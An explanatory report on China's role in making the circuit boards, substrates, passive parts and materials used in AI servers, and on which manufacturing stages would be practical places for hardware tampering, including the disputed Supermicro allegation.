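# Chinese circuit boards and components in AI servers assembled outside China

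## The parts of an AI server and the factories they pass through

An AI server is a computer built to train or run large AI models. Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of its arithmetic, and much of the rest of the machine supplies them with data and electricity and removes their heat. The chips sit on printed circuit boards (PCBs), which are stiff sheets of glass fibre and resin with copper wiring inside. Factories in China, and Chinese-owned factories elsewhere, make many of these boards and the small parts on them, while final assembly of the servers is moving to the United States, Mexico, Taiwan and Southeast Asia. Whether that move makes the servers harder to tamper with depends on what happens at the earlier stages and on how much workers there know about the product and its buyer.

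Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which the company sells as a whole rack, is a good current example. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count 72 GPU packages, 36 central processors (CPUs) and 36 switch chips that pass data between the GPUs. The GPUs and CPUs sit in eighteen flat drawers called compute trays, with four GPUs in each, and nine more trays hold the switch chips. Ten modules plug together inside each compute tray. Two of them, which Nvidia calls Strata, carry two GPUs and a CPU each. Four carry network chips, one is a "midplane" that joins the front of the tray to the back, and three handle power, the connection to the outside network, and management. So the compute trays of one rack contain at least 180 circuit boards, not counting those in the switch trays and power supplies.

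### From glass cloth to bare board

A Strata board starts as glass cloth, resin and copper foil. A laminate maker soaks the cloth in resin and presses foil onto it to make copper-clad laminate. Resin-soaked cloth that is only half cured, called prepreg, later bonds the board's layers together.

The fabricator buys these materials and turns them into a bare board, which has copper wiring but no parts. Schild (2025), speaking for the American board makers' association in *Testimony Before U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, names the main steps as laser drilling, laser imaging, etching, electroplating and lamination. A laser draws the wiring pattern on each copper-clad sheet, and a chemical bath etches away the copper outside the pattern. Workers stack the sheets with prepreg between them, and a hot press fuses the stack, permanently hiding the inner wiring from view. Drills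 then cut holes through the stack, and plating lines the holes with copper to connect the wiring on different layers. For the densest boards, the fabricator repeats these steps several times, adding layers to the outside each time.

AI server boards have three to five times as many layers as conventional designs, according to Evertiq's *PCB material shortages intensify as AI infrastructure absorbs laminate capacity* (2026). Published layer counts for the Rubin generation differ. The market research firm TrendForce, in *Rubin's Cableless Architecture and ASIC High-Layer HDI Designs* (2025), gave 24 layers for the switch board and up to 104 for the midplane and network boards. Three months later, Chu and colleagues put the switch board at 32, though the design may have changed by then. The next generation, Rubin Ultra, is heading toward 78 layers, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China's AI hardware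 push is moving beyond GPUs to the PCBs*, reports that drill bits wear out ten times faster on such boards. The 78-layer board carries high-speed signals inside Nvidia's coming Kyber rack, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, in *交期最长20周，高端PCB正在卡住AI扩产* (2026).

A board's materials matter as much as its number of layers. At these signal speeds, current flows mostly near the surface of the copper, so rough foil wastes power, and the surrounding glass and resin absorb some of the signal. Rubin boards therefore use smoother foil and lower-loss laminate than their predecessors, and few firms can make the best grades of these materials.

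### What the parts do

A GPU's contacts are too fine to solder directly to a large board, so the chipmaker's packaging partner first attaches the silicon to a chip substrate, a small board with much finer wiring. The finished package then goes onto the main board. The GPUs, CPUs and switch chips in one NVL72 rack need at least 144 such packages. According to TrendForce, substrates require a special glass that barely expands when heated. The substrate comes through a separate chain of suppliers and is already part of the package when the GPU reaches the factory that solders it to the main board.

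Connectors join one board to another. In the previous Blackwell generation, delicate cables made many of these connections inside the tray. In Rubin, the midplane and plug-in connectors from the American firm Amphenol replace those cables. Chu and colleagues report that a backplane of roughly five thousand copper cables still links the GPU trays to the switch trays.

Power modules convert the supply to the voltages that chips need. Four power shelves in the rack, with six supply units each, take in alternating current at 415 to 480 volts and put out direct current at 50 volts. On the Strata board, one converter steps this down to 12 volts, and a second set beside the processors lowers it to about 1 volt. The board draws about 4,800 watts, or 96 amps at 50 volts and 400 amps at 12 volts. Heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so supplying the board at 50 volts instead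 of 12 cuts the loss to about one-seventeenth. Many of these converters have a small digital controller with its own settings or firmware.

Passive parts are the resistors, capacitors and inductors that steady voltages and filter out noise. A large server board has thousands of them. They contain no logic, so they cannot run code. Manufacturers ship most of them on reels as standard catalogue parts.

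### The management controller

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small, inexpensive chip with its own processor, memory and network connection, and it keeps running when the server's main processors are off. Operators use it to turn a server on and off remotely, read its temperatures, access its console and update its firmware. In the reference design for the Rubin compute tray, an AST2600 controller from the Taiwanese firm Aspeed sits on the front-end network module. A separate management module holds further control and security hardware, including a chip that protects cryptographic keys.

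The BMC's own software normally sits in a small flash memory chip beside it, which the BMC reads each time it starts. The wires between the two usually follow a simple standard called SPI. *Week 7* (2026), lecture notes from a hardware security course at the University of New South Wales, points out that SPI has no built-in data protection, so any check on the data has to come from a higher layer. Without such a check, someone who alters the memory or inserts a device between the two chips could change what the BMC runs.

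The baseboard management controller (BMC) attracts attackers because of the access it gives. *The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a route to remote administrative login. The BMC can also act below the main operating system, where ordinary security software does not monitor activity, and it has a network link through which data could leave. Careful operators keep that link on a separate management network, which restricts traffic over the link but does not reduce the BMC's control over the server.

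### Mounting, testing and the numbered levels

Board mounting turns the bare board into an assembled one. A machine prints solder paste on the contacts, robots place the parts, and an oven melts the solder. Cameras and X-ray machines then check for bad solder joints, and testers check the circuits. Someone also loads firmware into the memory chips, either at this stage or later. Chu and colleagues name Wistron and Foxconn, both Taiwanese, as the main suppliers of board mounting for Blackwell and Rubin.

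With Rubin, the factory attaches the cold plate, the metal block through which coolant flows, as soon as it has mounted the parts. Previously this happened later, in the tray. On a Strata module, a single plate covers the whole board. The next factory can therefore no longer easily see the parts on the boards it receives.

The industry numbers the stages of server manufacturing from Level 1 to Level 12 (L1 to L12), but companies define them differently. The server builders AMAX (*Server Manufacturing Levels Defined*) and GIGABYTE (*Server Manufacturing Levels*) use L6 for a motherboard already fitted into a chassis, while SemiAnalysis uses it for board mounting.

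| Level | AMAX | GIGABYTE | Chu and colleagues, for Nvidia racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1–L5 | Metal and plastic parts, chassis, power supply, cables | Not defined | Not discussed |
| L6 | Motherboard fitted into chassis | Barebones server | Parts mounted on the board |
| L7–L9 | Cards, drives, processors and memory added | Varies by maker | Not discussed |
| L10 | Complete, tested server | Complete, tested server | Compute tray |
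| L11 | Servers built into racks | Servers built into a rack | Trays built into a rack |
| L12 | Several racks with software | Cluster of racks | Not discussed |

"Final assembly" here means building finished boards, cooling, power and cabling into a server or rack and testing it. It starts at L6 on AMAX's scale and at L10 in SemiAnalysis's usage. Both definitions exclude board mounting. AMAX's scale has no level for making a bare board or soldering parts to it, because it tracks the chassis, and the motherboard first appears at L6, already finished. A label such as "L11, made in Texas" can therefore be accurate without showing where the boards came from. Wistron has a final assembly plant in Texas where, according to Nvidia, it builds Grace Blackwell Ultra systems.

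Final assembly also requires less and less physical work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that Rubin's plug-in design cuts the time to assemble a compute tray from two hours to five minutes. Three firms, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, can automate this work; smaller builders either buy from them or work by hand. Final assemblers still have influence over software. GIGABYTE says that at L10 the builder may configure the BMC's firmware and the BIOS (the code that starts the main processor) and check their versions, and that at L11 it aligns firmware across the rack.

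### Who has the designs, and who knows the buyer

An attacker needs to understand a product to alter it usefully, and must also know where it is going if the target is a particular victim. These two kinds of knowledge are available at different points in the supply chain. The table shows where each is usually found, though contracts vary.

| Stage | Design information it holds | Knowledge of the eventual buyer |
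|---|---|---|
| Cloth, foil, resin, laminate | Material specifications | None as a rule |
| Bare board | Images of every layer, drilling data, list of connections for testing | Little, unless the buyer designed the board |
| Chip substrate | Substrate layout | Knows the chip company, seldom the server's buyer |
| Passive parts and connectors | Own part designs | Little; distributors often stand in between |
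| Power modules | Own circuit and controller firmware | Sometimes the server model |
| Board mounting | Parts list, placement data, test programs, often firmware | Server model; the buyer if the board is custom |
| Final assembly | Assembly instructions, configuration, firmware images | Yes, from the order |
| Shipping | None | Yes, from the address |

The full set of files, including the circuit diagram that shows what each wire is for, stays with the designer, which is Nvidia for most of a Rubin rack. Electronic Design's *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level* reports that the Vera Rubin tray specification is being offered to the Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares hardware designs. That specification describes how a tray fits a rack, which reveals far less than the layout of its boards would.

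A standard processor board has no fixed destination when the fabricator makes it. In the Blackwell generation, server builders bought finished processor boards from Nvidia and resold them to their own clients, so the same board could end up with almost anyone. The management module is an exception. Chu and colleagues say that the largest cloud companies usually design their own, so it can differ from one buyer to the next. A factory that makes one could work out the buyer from the first order, which is a concern because the module has control over the server.

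Resale can also hide a Chinese factory behind an American seller. Schild told the commission that some American fabricators pass commercial orders straight to Chinese factories and resell the boards at a markup, while others have the layers pressed in China and finish the boards in the United States. Schild's association lobbies for subsidies to domestic makers, so it has reason to stress the practice. But where it happens, the factory may not know who the end customer is, and customers who check only the seller's address may not realize that a Chinese factory was involved.

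### Tampering, and the separate risk of a cut-off

Security researchers distinguish seeding, which is tampering with hardware during manufacture, from interdiction, which is tampering with finished goods on their way to the customer. Mehta and colleagues draw this distinction in their account of Bloomberg's disputed story about spy chips on Supermicro boards, and they note that seeding requires detailed knowledge of how the target company operates. An interdictor can choose a shipment addressed to the target. Someone who seeds a standard board has to steer the altered units to the right buyer, or else alter a great many and accept that most will go to other buyers, any of whom might inspect them more closely.

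UNSW sorts the effects of altered boards into leaking information, changing function, denying service and degrading performance. Leaking information is spying, denying service and degrading performance are sabotage, and changing function could serve either purpose. An implant, meaning an unauthorised component or circuit added to hardware, has to do far more to spy than to sabotage. To spy, it must reach valuable data, such as the weights of a trained model, and then send that data out past any network monitoring. Sabotage requires only a failure, perhaps at a chosen moment. For example, a capacitor made to fail early could damage a server, though it could not copy data.

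A government or company can also cut off supply, withholding parts without altering them. The present shortage gives some idea of the effects, though nobody has imposed it. In November 2026 the trade body for electronics makers issued an alert, Global Electronics Association's *Growing Shortages Across the PCB Supply Chain Threaten the Next Wave* (2026). An account of the alert by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, *美国行业协会预警：全球电路板短缺危机正在蔓延* (2026), says that demand exceeds supply at every step from glass cloth and resin to finished boards, and that the association expects no real relief before the middle of 2028. Evertiq's *PCB shortage could rival 2021 chip crisis, industry association warns* (2026) reports that AI is absorbing the scarce capacity. Some board makers have told existing customers that they will now accept only AI server work, and SABIC supplies about 70% of the world's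 high-purity PPE resin, a laminate ingredient, according to EMSNow's *AI Buildout Reshapes the Electronics Supply Chain*.

The tiers of supply, from raw material to rack, rank quite differently by risk of shortage than by risk of tampering. Glass cloth is a serious chokepoint but a very poor place to hide a spying device. A BMC's memory chip may be easy to buy from several countries and still be worth an attacker's trouble. The concern here is tampering, so shortages matter mainly when they push a buyer toward substitute parts or subcontractors it has had no time to vet.

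## How much of each tier is made in China

Estimates of China's share of the world's circuit boards range from about a third to 60%, mostly because they measure different things. An estimate can count boards made in China, whoever owns the factory, or boards made by Chinese-owned companies, wherever their factories are. It can weight boards by price, or by number or area, in which case a toy's board counts as much as a server's. It can also cover only boards good enough for AI servers.

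A factory's location and ownership both affect the risk of tampering. Location determines which government can send in officials, and a Taiwanese-owned plant near Shanghai is as subject to Chinese law as a Chinese-owned one. The owner appoints the managers and holds the customer's files, even when a Chinese firm's plant is in Thailand.

Grade matters because AI is still a small part of the trade, so a country could make most of the world's circuit boards without making any for AI servers. Victory Giant Technology's *Global Offering*, the prospectus for its April 2026 share sale in Hong Kong, reports that AI and high-performance computing accounted for $6.0 billion of the $75.0 billion of boards sold worldwide in 2024, or 8%. Victory Giant, a board maker in Guangdong province that supplies Nvidia, paid the consultancy Frost & Sullivan to study the market for the prospectus.

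### Bare boards by location and by owner

The most complete counts come from the Taiwan Printed Circuit Association (TPCA), a trade body, and Taiwan's government-backed Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). TPCA's *AI Servers and EVs Drive China's PCB to $26.79B in 2024* (2024) reports that factories in China made 51% of the world's circuit board output in 2023, while Chinese-owned firms made 30.5%.

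Foreign-owned factories in China account for the gap. According to ITRI's *2025 Global HDI Industry Overview*, factories in China made an estimated $42.9 billion of boards in 2024, or 53% of a world total of $80.9 billion. TPCA (2025) reported that Chinese-owned firms made $27.95 billion of boards worldwide that year. Even if all of those boards were made in China, foreign-owned factories there would have made the other $15 billion, about 35% of the country's output.

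Taiwanese-owned firms must make much of that. ITRI estimates that they made about $25.4 billion of boards in 2024, but all the factories in Taiwan made only $9.0 billion. At least $16.4 billion therefore came from Taiwanese-owned plants abroad. Southeast Asia's entire output, under all owners, was $7.8 billion. So Taiwanese firms made at least $8.6 billion of boards somewhere else, and they have the plants to do so in mainland China, such as Compeq's in Chongqing and Unimicron's in Suzhou.

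The Chinese-owned share of the global PCB market is rising quickly. It reached 34.9% in 2024, which put China ahead of Taiwan, and in December 2025 TPCA forecast 37.6% for that year. The result was slightly higher, at 38.0%, according to TPCA's November figures, which 蘇 (2026) reported for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk in *全球PCB市場版圖洗牌 中日韓合計市占逾六成*. Taiwanese firms held nearly 30% in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Prismark in TechNews' *Prismark：AI 推升 PCB 市場成長 16.7%，台廠占全球近三成產值* (2026).

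The gap is likely to widen. TPCA expects Chinese-owned output to grow by 34.1% in 2026, to $47.7 billion. *AI熱浪 台灣PCB上半年產值5,247億元新高 全年首破兆可期* (蘇, 2026) gives a forecast of 24.2% for Taiwanese-owned firms. TPCA also expects Chinese, Japanese and South Korean firms together to hold more than 60% of the 2026 market. If so, the Chinese-owned share should be about 40% or more.

Chinese firms still made 94.1% of their boards by value in China in 2025, 蘇 reports. Japanese firms made only 45.2% of theirs in Japan, and South Korean firms made 57.7% of theirs in South Korea. A board maker's nationality is therefore a good guide to where the board was made if the firm is Chinese, but a poor one if it is Japanese.

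The United States once made nearly 30% of the world's boards and now makes 4%, according to Schild's testimony for the American board makers' association. In a June 2026 CNBC article, Schild put mainland China's share at six boards in ten (reprinted for the trade site EMSNow by Read (2026), *Hidden beneath AI chips, Chinese-made circuit boards raise national security concerns*). That is higher than ITRI's 53%, perhaps partly because China's output has grown since 2024. China's many low-priced boards would also raise the figure if Schild was counting boards and not dollars, but the article does not give the basis.

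These percentages are approximate. Early in 2026, TPCA and ITRI put world output for 2025 at $92.36 billion, according to the trade publication I-Connect007, while Prismark put it at $85.8 billion. The Chinese-owned share for 2023 is 30.5% in TPCA's release but 32.5% in ITRI's later overview. The totals also include flexible boards and chip substrates. Chinese firms are weak in advanced substrates, so their share of the ordinary rigid boards used in servers may well be higher than their overall share.

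### High-density boards, and which country WUS belongs to

Fabricators build up the densest boards, called high-density interconnect (HDI) boards, in repeated rounds. The GPU modules in Nvidia's Blackwell generation use 20-layer HDI boards. The CPU boards also have 20 or more layers, but with ordinary drilled holes.

By ownership, Taiwanese firms had the largest share of the $13.2 billion HDI market in 2024, with 38.7%, according to ITRI. Chinese firms had 32.9%, Austrian firms 8.6%, American firms 8.3%, Japanese firms 8.0% and South Korean firms 3.5%. Compeq of Taiwan was the largest maker, with 10.7%, followed by AT&S of Austria and TTM of the United States.

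The Taiwanese lead depends on how ITRI classifies WUS Printed Circuit, which has its headquarters in Kunshan, in Jiangsu province, and is listed in Shenzhen. ITRI counts WUS as Taiwanese because its capital came from Taiwan. Others count it as Chinese, including Cao (2026) in *China's circuit-board makers push capex towards record to feed AI boom*. WUS held 5.7% of the HDI market, and if it is counted as Chinese, Chinese firms lead with 38.6% to Taiwan's 33.0%. The classification makes little difference to a buyer worried about tampering, because WUS is run from Kunshan either way.

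HDI is also a poor proxy for AI boards, because phones accounted for 27.7% of HDI output by value in 2024 and AI servers for only 3.6%, up from 1.9% the year before. ITRI estimated the shares from product ranges and financial reports, since most companies do not report HDI sales separately.

### Are nearly all AI boards made in China?

The CNBC article that Read reprinted states that "nearly all AI circuit boards, for Nvidia and others, are made in China". It gives no figure for this. Other published numbers look flatly incompatible with it:

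| Claim | Date | Chinese share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC article, reprinted by Read | June 2026 | "Nearly all" | AI boards by location |
| Victory Giant Technology | First half of 2025 | At least 35% | AI and high-performance computing boards, by firm's headquarters |
| ITRI | 2024 | 32.9% | HDI boards by owner |
| Gao | January 2026 | 8.3% | "High-end" boards, apparently by owner |

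*China Circuit Board Makers at the Chokepoint of the AI Race* (Gao, 2026), a column by a specialist in the overseas expansion of Chinese technology firms, gives the lowest figure for Taiwanese companies' share of the high-end market, at 34%. It does not define "high-end" or name a source. Gao also says that for designs with 14 or more layers, the share of good boards in each batch is 10 to 15 percentage points lower at mainland factories than at Taiwanese ones.

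The 8.3% figure is much too low for AI boards now, even if it was once right for some category. Victory Giant alone went from 1.7% of the world market for AI and high-performance computing boards in 2024 to 13.8% in the first half of 2025. The South China Morning Post reports that the company set up a division for high-density boards in 2019, joined the supply chain for Nvidia's H-series chips in 2023 and became a tier-one supplier in 2024. Because the market is changing this fast, any figure from 2024 is a weak guide to the end of 2026.

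The prospectus comes closest to a direct measurement. It ranks the ten largest makers of AI and high-performance computing boards, giving the rivals' headquarters but not their names. Six are based in mainland China and together held 35.0% of the market in the first half of 2025. Three Taiwanese firms held 5.6% and one American firm 4.6%. One of the six, with 5.3%, fits the description of WUS, so ITRI would presumably count it as Taiwanese.

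That leaves 55% of the market with firms outside the top ten. If the six mainland firms made 94.1% of their AI boards at home, as Chinese-owned board makers do on average, their Chinese factories supplied about 33% of the world's AI boards. If those other firms had 53% of their output in China, like the industry as a whole, they would add another 29 points. The total is 62%, before counting anything that the American and Taiwanese firms in the ranking made on the mainland. This rough guess suggests that most AI boards came from China in 2025, though a substantial minority did not.

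The shares in this ranking don't seem plausible, though. The tenth firm held 1.3%, so the 55% held by firms outside the top ten would have to be split among more than forty of them. For the most difficult product, HDI boards with at least three extra layers on each side, Victory Giant has 44.6% of AI sales and the tenth firm has 0.2%, so about two hundred smaller firms would have to share the rest. But ITRI says only a few manufacturers can reliably mass-produce the most complex AI boards. Either Frost & Sullivan missed a lot of the rivals' sales or it overestimated the market.

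Frost & Sullivan quite possibly overestimated the market. It puts AI sales of this kind of board at $1.3 billion in 2024, while ITRI's percentages imply about $0.5 billion for HDI boards in AI servers, though Frost & Sullivan's figure also includes other high-performance computing. Victory Giant paid 400,000 yuan for the Frost & Sullivan study, but if the real market was smaller, the company's share of it was larger than the prospectus claims.

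The claims conflict partly because some go by where a board is made and others by who owns the plant, and partly because they cover different dates and grades of board. CNBC's claim is about location, so it would include boards from the Chongqing plant of Compeq, a Taiwanese company. "Nearly all" could be true of particular Nvidia boards, but the published evidence doesn't establish it for all AI boards, and there are known exceptions. For example, Global Brands Manufacture, a Taiwanese firm, mass-produces AI server boards in Penang, Malaysia, according to I-Connect007.

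World shares also count boards in AI servers that never leave China. ITRI reports that Huawei and Inspur, which build servers there, have been moving to local suppliers, and that the board makers Victory Giant and Delton expanded partly to serve that demand. China's share of the boards in servers bound for American data centres could therefore be lower than its share of all AI boards. It could also be higher, if Nvidia relies on Victory Giant more than other chip companies do. None of the published shares separates boards by where the finished server goes.

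### Chip substrates

The substrates under AI GPUs come mostly from outside China, contrary to the usual premise that a server's boards and small parts are largely made in Chinese factories. TPCA gives Ibiden, a Japanese company, 70% of the market for these substrates. Taiwan News, reporting on the same study, puts the share at "up to 70%", so it may be safer to treat the figure as a ceiling. Ibiden makes its most advanced substrates mainly in Gifu prefecture, in central Japan.

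The challengers are mostly Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese as well. Toppan and Kyocera of Japan are adding production lines. In South Korea, Samsung Electro-Mechanics is expanding to supply substrates for GPUs and servers, and Korea Circuit is getting more orders from networking-chip makers such as Broadcom. In Taiwan, Unimicron's main business is substrates, and Zhen Ding is spending NT$8 billion on capacity in Kaohsiung. Austria's AT&S has substrate factories in Chongqing, and in 2026 it announced an investment of up to €2 billion in its plant at Kulim, Malaysia. According to Schild, the United States makes less than 1% of the world's substrates.

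Chinese firms are trying to enter the substrate market from the cheaper end. Gao estimates that Shennan Circuits, of Shenzhen, makes advanced substrates for 18% less than Taiwanese market leaders, and says Huawei has moved up to 30% of its orders for high-end base-station substrates to mainland suppliers. Supplying substrates for base stations is still far from supplying them for Nvidia's GPUs. A chip company typically takes two to four years to approve a new supplier of CPU and GPU substrates, so Chinese firms that start now would reach volume production near the end of the decade.

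National averages can be misleading about where a particular component is made. Japanese board makers produce more than half of their output abroad, but flexible boards, the kind used in phones, make up 47.2% of that overseas output and substrates 27.7%. The overall overseas share therefore doesn't show where Ibiden makes a GPU substrate.

### Connectors, power modules and passive parts

The evidence for these tiers is who the leading makers are and where they run factories, which is weaker than TPCA's counts of output. It can show that Chinese companies do not dominate a tier, but not how many of the parts are made in China.

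American firms, including Amphenol and Molex, lead in high-speed connectors for servers. Their rivals include Luxshare, which is Chinese, and Foxconn's connector business, which is Taiwanese. Amphenol, which supplies Nvidia's Rubin trays, and Molex have both run large factories in China for many years, so an American brand on a connector does not show where it was made. A server builder would have to ask which plant makes each part number.

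Power modules combine products from several industries that are based in different places. Monolithic Power Systems of the United States, Infineon of Germany and Renesas of Japan design many of the controller chips that regulate voltage beside a processor. Monolithic Power Systems outsources the manufacture of its chips and tests many of them at its own site in Chengdu. The larger units that power a whole rack come mainly from Taiwanese companies such as Delta Electronics and Lite-On. Delta has big plants in Dongguan and near Suzhou, and others in Taiwan and Thailand. A power module can therefore have an American controller, a Taiwanese brand and a Chinese assembly line. The controller's design and the place where its settings or firmware are loaded matter most for tampering, and a "made in" label may not identify either.

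Ceramic capacitors are the most numerous passive parts on a server board. The leading makers are Murata, TDK and Taiyo Yuden of Japan, Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea and Yageo of Taiwan. Chinese producers such as Fenghua and Three-Circle are stronger in ordinary grades than in the small, high-capacitance parts packed around a GPU. Japanese and South Korean companies own most of this tier, and Chinese-owned firms are some way behind.

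Two capacitors with the same brand and similar specifications may come from different countries. Murata makes capacitors in Japan, China (Wuxi), the Philippines and Thailand. Samsung Electro-Mechanics makes them in South Korea (Busan), China (Tianjin) and the Philippines, and TDK has a plant in Xiamen, China. The label on a reel normally gives the country of origin, but once a capacitor is on a board, nobody can read its origin from the part.

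Factories in China probably matter more for resistors and common inductors, which are cheaper and easier to make. Yageo, the largest maker of chip resistors, has long produced them in Suzhou and Dongguan as well as in Taiwan. Sunlord, an inductor maker in Shenzhen, competes with TDK, Murata and Delta's subsidiary Cyntec. Overall, many of the small parts appear to come from factories in China, mostly foreign-owned ones, but the most demanding grades tend to be made in Japan and South Korea.

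### Laminate, glass cloth, copper foil and drill bits

The dependence often runs the other way upstream, with Chinese board makers buying their best materials and machines from abroad.

Laminate makers grade their products by how little signal the material absorbs, using a scale based on Panasonic's Megtron series. A higher number means the material absorbs less. According to ITRI, Nvidia's GB200 modules combine grade M7 with M4, and its GB300 modules combine M8 with M4. M7 costs four to five times as much as M4, and M8 up to ten times as much. Chinese suppliers are strong in the middle grades but still struggling with the highest. According to Gao, Shengyi Technology has 30% of China's domestic market for high-speed, high-frequency laminate, and its prices are about 15% below those of Japanese rivals. But 蘇 reports that in November 2026 Chinese suppliers of M9 were still working to pass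 customers' tests and to produce it steadily in volume. Elite Material of Taiwan and Doosan of South Korea are major suppliers of the higher grades, and Elite Material makes much of its laminate in mainland China.

Japan leads in low-expansion glass cloth and in the insulating film, developed by Ajinomoto, that substrate makers build up in layers. Japanese substrate makers have no privileged access to either material because the suppliers sell worldwide, so they face the same shortages and rising costs as their foreign competitors. Gao estimated 2026 demand for high-grade glass fibre at 50% above supply.

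Until recently, only a handful of Japanese and European companies made the ultra-thin copper foil for the fastest boards. Gao reports that Defu Technology, a Chinese company, now supplies foil for Nvidia's servers. Nippon Denkai, an older Japanese competitor, filed for bankruptcy protection in November 2024, which ITRI blames on volatile copper prices, equipment failure and a shortage of workers, among other causes.

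Chinese firms are further along in drill bits. Stokel-Walker describes Beijing as racing to corner the market in copper foil and micro-drill bits. The Chinese firms Dtech and Jinzhou are among the leading makers of bits, alongside Union Tool of Japan. Chinese factories have traditionally had to import the machines that do laser drilling and project the wiring pattern, at high prices and with long waits. Han's CNC, a Chinese supplier, is now developing equipment with board makers for AI work.

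### The expansion of 2026

Chinese board makers are spending heavily, mostly in China. Cao reports that more than 20 of them announced expansion plans in the first half of 2026. Victory Giant's capital spending in the first quarter was 3.6 billion yuan (about $530 million), nearly five times as much as a year earlier. WUS more than doubled its capital spending over the same period, to 1.5 billion yuan.

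Victory Giant also has plants in Thailand and Vietnam, but it planned to spend 74% of the money from its Hong Kong listing on production in mainland China, according to Newswav's *China's Victory Giant seeks $2.2 billion in Hong Kong listing*. That would be about $1.6 billion of the $2.2 billion it sought.

Demand seems sufficient to fill the new factories for a while. An industry executive told the state news agency Xinhua in August that some leading makers had orders through 2027, and its *Economic Watch* (2026) reports that prices for high-speed boards had more than quadrupled. In TPCA's survey, 23 of 25 large Chinese board makers increased their revenue in the first half of the year. Some of this growth comes from higher prices, so a 34% increase in the value of output means a smaller increase in the number of boards.

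Gao says, citing only unnamed reports, that mainland firms are adding capacity three times as fast as their Taiwanese rivals. Even a smaller lead would raise the Chinese-owned share further. Southeast Asia is growing too, but from a lower base. It makes about 12.3% of the world's boards by value, and local firms make only about 1%, according to I-Connect007. In 2025, output was $5.06 billion in Thailand, $4.15 billion in Vietnam and $2.09 billion in Malaysia, together less than a third of what factories in China made in 2024.

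| Tier | Where the factories are | Who owns the leading makers | Quality of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare boards, all grades | China about 53% by value (2024); Southeast Asia about 12% | Chinese 38.0%, Taiwanese nearly 30% (2025) | Good; regular counts, though world totals differ by several per cent |
| HDI boards | No share by location; Taiwanese firms have plants in China | Taiwanese 38.7%, Chinese 32.9% (2024); the order reverses if WUS counts as Chinese | Fair; estimated from company reports |
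| Boards for AI servers | Probably most in China | Firms with mainland headquarters at least 35% (first half of 2025) | Poor; one commissioned study with doubtful totals |
| Substrates for AI GPUs | Mainly Japan | Ibiden of Japan up to 70% | Fair on ownership; one estimate |
| Connectors | China and many other countries | Mainly American; some Taiwanese and Chinese | Poor; makers and plants only |
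| Power modules | China, Taiwan, Thailand and elsewhere | American, German and Japanese for controllers; Taiwanese for rack units | Poor; makers and plants only |
| Ceramic capacitors | Japan, South Korea, China, Southeast Asia | Mainly Japanese and South Korean | Poor; makers and plants only |
| Resistors and inductors | China and Taiwan prominent | Taiwanese, Japanese and Chinese | Poor; makers and plants only |
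| Top-grade laminate | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and China | Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese; Chinese firms catching up | Poor; few comparable shares |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Mainly Japan | Mainly Japanese | Fair on who leads; no shares |
| Copper foil for the fastest boards | Japan and Europe, now also China | Japanese and European; one Chinese supplier in Nvidia's chain | Poor; isolated reports |
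| Drill bits | China and Japan | Chinese and Japanese | Poor; makers only |

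## What makes a tier a practical place to tamper, and what the record shows

If China has a large share of a tier, many factories there could alter the part. Most alterations would achieve nothing or produce a faulty part that the customer sends back. A tier is a practical place to tamper only if someone there could add or alter hardware with a realistic chance of a useful result, which requires an attacker to meet six conditions.

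### The six conditions

An attacker needs access to the part and enough time to alter it. A factory has both for whatever it makes, and so does anyone who can bribe its managers, plant an employee or use state authority. Attackers can also get access without a foreign factory. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* (2019), which draws on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reports that American intelligence agencies warned in a secret 2009 estimate that even if the United States kept foreign hardware out of sensitive networks, adversaries could still use front companies and insiders in American firms.

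The altered part must also sit where it affects an important signal or power supply, such as the link between the BMC and its firmware memory. A bare board carries every signal, and whoever mounts the parts can choose where to put an extra one. A capacitor maker has no such choice, because the server's designer decides where each capacitor goes.

Once in place, the part has to be usable for spying or sabotage. Spying requires an added chip or altered firmware in an existing chip, while sabotage may need only a physical effect such as overheating. Board mounting is the first stage where workers routinely handle the board's chips, and often its firmware, together.

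The change then has to pass each factory's inspections and electrical tests, and later a load test of the finished server. An extra part on a very fast signal line is likely to disturb the signal, so slow management lines are easier to tamper with. A factory that runs its own tests could ignore the results, but the next company in the chain may repeat the tests.

The altered part must also reach the intended victim, which is hard to arrange with a standard board. It is somewhat easier with AI servers because a few cloud companies buy a large share of them. An attacker who altered boards at random would probably reach one of those companies, but would have to alter many boards to be sure of reaching a particular machine.

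Finally, a spy needs a way to collect the data, and a saboteur needs a way to trigger the effect. The trigger could be an outside signal, a date or a condition inside the machine. Without one, failures happen at random and look like poor quality, so the buyer changes supplier.

The table rates the main stages on five of these conditions. It leaves out access because every stage has access to its own product. The ratings are rough judgements for a server without defences such as secure boot.

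| Stage | Position | Ability to act | Survival through testing | Delivery to a chosen victim | Collection or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare board | Good | Poor, unless the factory buries a part inside | Fair | Poor for standard boards | Poor |
| Passive parts | Left to chance | Physical failure only | Good if the part meets its specification | Very poor | Very poor |
| Power modules | Good, but only for the power supply | Good where there is a digital controller | Good | Fair | Fair |
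| Board mounting | Good | Good | Good; the factory runs many of the tests | Fair; good for custom boards | Good, through the BMC |
| Final assembly | Good for firmware; poor for parts under a cold plate | Good, mainly through firmware | Good; few tests follow | Good | Good, through the BMC |
| Shipping | Good | Good | Good; the factory tests are over | Very good | Good, through the BMC |

### The Supermicro allegation

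Bloomberg Businessweek published the best-known allegation of factory tampering in October 2018, and nobody has publicly confirmed it since. The magazine reported that Chinese military operatives had put tiny chips on the server motherboards of Supermicro, a company in San Jose, California. *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships* (Meyer, 2018) summarised the claim that the chips were added during manufacture in China. Bloomberg's story relied on 17 anonymous sources, according to The Intercept, and named Apple and Amazon among some 30 alleged American victims.

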